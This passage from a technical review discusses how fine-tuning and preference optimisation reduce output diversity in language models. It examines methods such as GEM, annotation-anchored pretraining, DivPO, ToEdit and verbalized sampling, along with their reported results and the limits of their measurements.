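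Both runs used the same data, so the objective must account for part of the narrowing. Two common protections against overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input, left entropy at 0.41 and 0.43.

The gain in entropy is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary SFT followed by sampling at a higher temperature has the same optimum. At that optimum, GEM gives each output a probability proportional to p^β, where p is its probability in the training data. With β at 0.7, a 90/10 split becomes about 82/18, and the equivalent sampling temperature is 1.43 (1/0.7). GEM would then exactly undo the effect of sampling the teacher at a temperature of 0.7, but it would not restore answers missing from the data, because their p is zero and raising zero to the power 0.7 still gives zero. The model can still produce such answers only because real training stops before the optimum. The smaller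 drop on general benchmarks is better evidence that GEM preserves what the model learned in pretraining, since changing the temperature afterwards would not restore lost knowledge.

The HumanEval result gives some evidence about rare successes, since 100 attempts can include correct programs that the model seldom writes. But the test doesn't show whether the model can still write a particular unusual solution.

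*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the weakness of cross-entropy as affecting relatively small datasets. However, adding data does not reliably fix this if the new examples cover the same narrow range.

### Descriptions of meaning learned in pretraining

GEM protects all kinds of alternatives, including some that post-training should remove. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve diversity only in what answers are about.

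Annotation-anchored training begins in pretraining. A Qwen 3 model writes short tags for each chunk of a document, such as its topic, location and the people involved, and the developers place the tags before the chunk. The base model learns to predict suitable tags from the preceding text and then to write text that fits them. In SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags for the answer and the answer itself, but the loss excludes the tags' values. Training therefore teaches the model how to write an answer with a given meaning, without teaching it which meanings are common in the SFT data. When someone uses the model, it first generates tags and then writes an answer that fits them.

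If z stands for the meaning of an answer y to a prompt x, ordinary SFT aims for

Σ R*(z | x) · Q*(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all meanings, R* is the mix of meanings in the SFT data and Q* is the way of expressing each one. Anchored training keeps Q* but replaces R* with R, the mix learned in pretraining.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes, with and without tags, on equal numbers of tokens, then fine-tuned them on Tülu 3's SFT data. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight attributes of each story, including genre, location and the main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of the labels.

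| | 0.6B parameters | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pretrained without tags | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but without tags before the answer | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The claim that anchored training causes six times less diversity loss than ordinary SFT is based on the largest model, where anchored training lowers entropy by 0.26 and ordinary SFT by 1.68. The same calculation gives smaller factors for the other two models, 3.7 for the smallest and 2.3 for the middle one.

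The last row shows that the variety comes from the tags. When the model answers without them, its stories are about as narrow as after ordinary SFT, or narrower. Anchored SFT also did little for models pretrained without tags, so a developer can't simply add the method to an existing model.

Anchoring had little effect on ability, with average accuracy on nine benchmarks at most 1.4 points above or below that of ordinary SFT. The anchored model's stories were also more varied than those from ordinary SFT at the same level of judged quality. However, small models write weak stories, and one sample from the anchored model drifts from a soaring crime rate to cities that "grew strange".

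Springer and colleagues also report that diversity loss worsens with model size. Their main evidence comes from released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once helped but did not close the gap. They propose that larger models fit the post-training data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. In their own training runs, models were less varied when they predicted held-out SFT data better or were trained on more examples.

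The effect of size is less clear within those runs, where the loss of entropy on stories was 1.38, 1.83 and 1.68 as size increased. The released assistants had also gone through preference training, so their results don't isolate the effect of SFT.

In a further experiment, Springer and colleagues trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied data produced more varied output. After anchored training, the variety of the output depended much less on the variety of the data, and hardly at all when the sets differed in personas instead of topics. This is good evidence that narrow SFT data causes narrow output. It doesn't show that synthetic data is worse than equally narrow human data, because models wrote all the stories.

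These experiments measure average variety, so the method could lose many rare locations without much effect on the results.

### Rare answers in preference pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, left the DPO loss unchanged and altered the choice of pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would now take the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
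2. DivPO instead forms two groups. One holds every answer whose score is within ρ per cent of the top of the score range, and the other holds every answer within ρ per cent of the bottom.
3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the group of answers, or because a model judge picks it.

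| Metaphor | Reward | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 0.90 | 30% |
| A thief | 0.85 | 12% |
| A loaf going stale | 0.75 | 0.5% |
| A clock | 0.25 | 20% |
| A number | 0.10 | 2% |

DPO trains the model to prefer the river to the number. The scores span 0.80, so with ρ at 25 per cent the high-scoring and low-scoring groups each span 0.20. DivPO therefore trains the model to prefer the loaf to the clock, which makes a good but rare answer more likely and a poor but common one less likely. With ρ at zero, DivPO is identical to DPO.

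Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. They sampled 10,000 people from each model and divided the number of different names by the number of correctly formatted outputs. The original Llama got the format right less than half the time, which raises its score, because smaller samples tend to contain a lower share of repeats. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts. The online versions kept drawing new candidates from the model as it trained.

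| | Correctly formatted | Different names | Different cities | Different occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 4,551 | 1,390 | 630 | 1,270 |
| DPO | 9,925 | 2,280 | 1,040 | 2,770 |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 1,160 | 320 | 1,080 |
| Online DivPO (by word frequency) | 9,980 | 5,190 | 4,530 | 6,490 |

Online DivPO produced more than four times as many different names as online DPO, with a slightly higher average quality score. The choice of preference pairs therefore matters a great deal. Counting different names is also more informative about the tail than an average distance would be. But the reward checked only the format, so an invented city counted as a new one.

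The gain in diversity was smaller for longer text. When asked to list five words for a story with a given title, the model trained with DivPO, with ρ at 30 per cent, produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than the one trained with DPO, but its quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama turn each list into a one-paragraph story. Stories from DivPO's lists contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, and 6 per cent more than those from Llama's own lists.

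DivPO can only prefer an answer that is in its candidate pool, and even a pool of 100, the size used in the keyword test, will usually lack a very rare answer. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) add candidates from the base model, which still gives a wider range of answers than the post-trained model. The post-trained model rewrites these candidates, and a filter removes unsafe ones and ones that follow instructions poorly.

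### Editing human text

Another way to preserve the range of human data is to generate less of the training text. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) first compared human text with Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection generated by a Mixtral model. Under Llama 3 8B, the human texts had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while nearly all the synthetic texts were below 14. Selecting the synthetic texts that most resembled human ones did not correct this narrow range, because selection can't add kinds of text that the generator never produced.

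Zhu and colleagues' method, ToEdit, starts with human text and replaces individual tokens. Llama 3 8B calculates the probability of each token from the words before it. If the probability is at least 0.99, ToEdit draws a new token from the model's eight most likely candidates. It leaves every other token unchanged, including all the low-probability ones.

The method preserves rare content because it leaves the human text almost intact. If the model gives the original token a probability of 0.99 or more, sampling from the model's probabilities will return the same token at least 99 times in 100. In Zhu and colleagues' biomedical data, about 27 per cent of tokens had a probability above 0.9, so editing would change fewer than three tokens in a thousand.

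They also analysed repeated editing in a linear regression and state that the error never exceeds twice the first model's error. This can hold only if the edits are limited, because editing every label in every round would amount to replacing the data, and the error would then grow with each generation. Their second bound assumes that the amount of editing shrinks by a constant factor each round.

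In SFT trials with Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues compared edited versions of six instruction and code datasets with the originals. The edited versions raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.25 to 0.47 points, which supports the view that the edits are harmless. But the trials didn't measure diversity, so they don't show whether the method preserves more of it in a post-trained model than fully generated answers would.

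### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Like KITE's sampling rule, a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less* why this recovers so little diversity. At individual steps in writing a story, they let the model complete the text after each possible next token and had a judge decide whether the result was valid. Far down the ranking, valid tokens were mixed with invalid ones, so no cut-off could keep the valid tokens and exclude the invalid ones. The losses multiply over a long answer. If a strict cut-off removes 10 per cent of the valid continuations at each of fifty steps, the model can still produce only 0.5 per cent of the valid answers. Larger models did only slightly better.

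Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, which changes the request made to the model, as a response to typicality bias. The prompt asks for five answers with a probability for each, drawn either from the whole distribution or from its tails, where each answer should have a probability below 0.10. They reason that post-training makes a model give its most typical reply to any request, so a request for one joke produces a familiar joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes produces a range of them.

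Verbalized sampling was tested on poems at each training stage of Tülu 3 70B. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. After DPO, a direct request kept 23.8 per cent of that diversity and verbalized sampling kept 66.8 per cent. Both prompts used the same weights, so much of the variety that seems lost after post-training is still available under a different prompt, though about a third was not recovered.

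Some of the gain from verbalized sampling comes from writing several answers together. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average was 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, which adds probabilities to the list. For stories, the plain list raised the average only from 2.74 to 2.76, while verbalized sampling raised it to 3.06.

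The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 46 of 100 tasks, the model gave every outcome it listed a probability of zero, and for 14 more, it listed only outcomes outside the allowed set.

Verbalized sampling also produced better training data. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 mathematics problems and trained three small models on them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8 per cent without this training, 30.6 with problems from direct requests, 34.3 with problems from plain lists and 36.1 with verbalized sampling. The repetitive problems from direct requests therefore lowered average accuracy, while more varied problems from the same generators raised it.

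Whether asking a model for a distribution brings out rare answers depends on the task. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model to choose a travel destination. In 300 separate requests at a temperature of 1, the model named only Chicago's two main airports. A single request for a distribution produced 34 destinations, too many to be just another set of common answers, although the top five held 46 per cent of the stated probability.

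*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of a simple question's valid answers that a model produced. It compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers.

| Answers generated, up to | Llama 8B, plain request (%) | Llama 8B, verbalized sampling (%) | GPT-4o, plain request (%) | GPT-4o, verbalized sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
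| 100 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 77.6 |
| 1,000 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 92.0 |

Verbalized sampling and plain lists both eventually reached rare answers, but asking for probabilities did not help. With a reworded prompt, verbalized sampling did slightly better than plain lists for Llama but still did worse for GPT-4o. In Zhang and colleagues' own coverage test, verbalized sampling did better than plain lists, so the benefit of asking for probabilities seems to depend on the prompt and the model.

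For poems and stories, which have no complete list of valid answers, the trials measured only average variety. This can be high even when rare answers are missing. If a model gave the same five wholly unrelated metaphors every time it was asked for five, thirty answers from six requests would have an embedding distance of about 0.83, compared with zero for thirty copies of one metaphor. The probabilities in the list don't show whether rare answers are missing either, because an answer that the model labels as 5 per cent likely could appear in every list.

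### Story patterns that still narrow

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found that a model's stories became less varied in their emotional arcs (how the feelings in a story change from beginning to end) and types of opening, even when the model had gone through training designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge such training by differences in wording or embeddings. These measures can miss both kinds of narrowing, because a story can have an unusual setting and vocabulary and still follow a familiar plan.

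The paper's preliminary explanation is that preference data contains unintended signals, which training exploits and amplifies. This is plausible because DPO turned a difference of one section heading into a difference of dozens. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that end in reconciliation, most stories in DivPO's top group may end that way. Choosing the story with the rarest words from that group would then widen the vocabulary while reinforcing the ending.

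*Narrative Flattening* (2026) also reports that post-training compresses the themes, emotions and style of fiction. It criticises earlier work for measuring repeated tokens and embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. Springer and colleagues' labels cover more than most measures because they include narrative structure, but an average over eight attributes could rise because of new names and places alone. All their stories also began with the same words, which limits what the test can show about openings.
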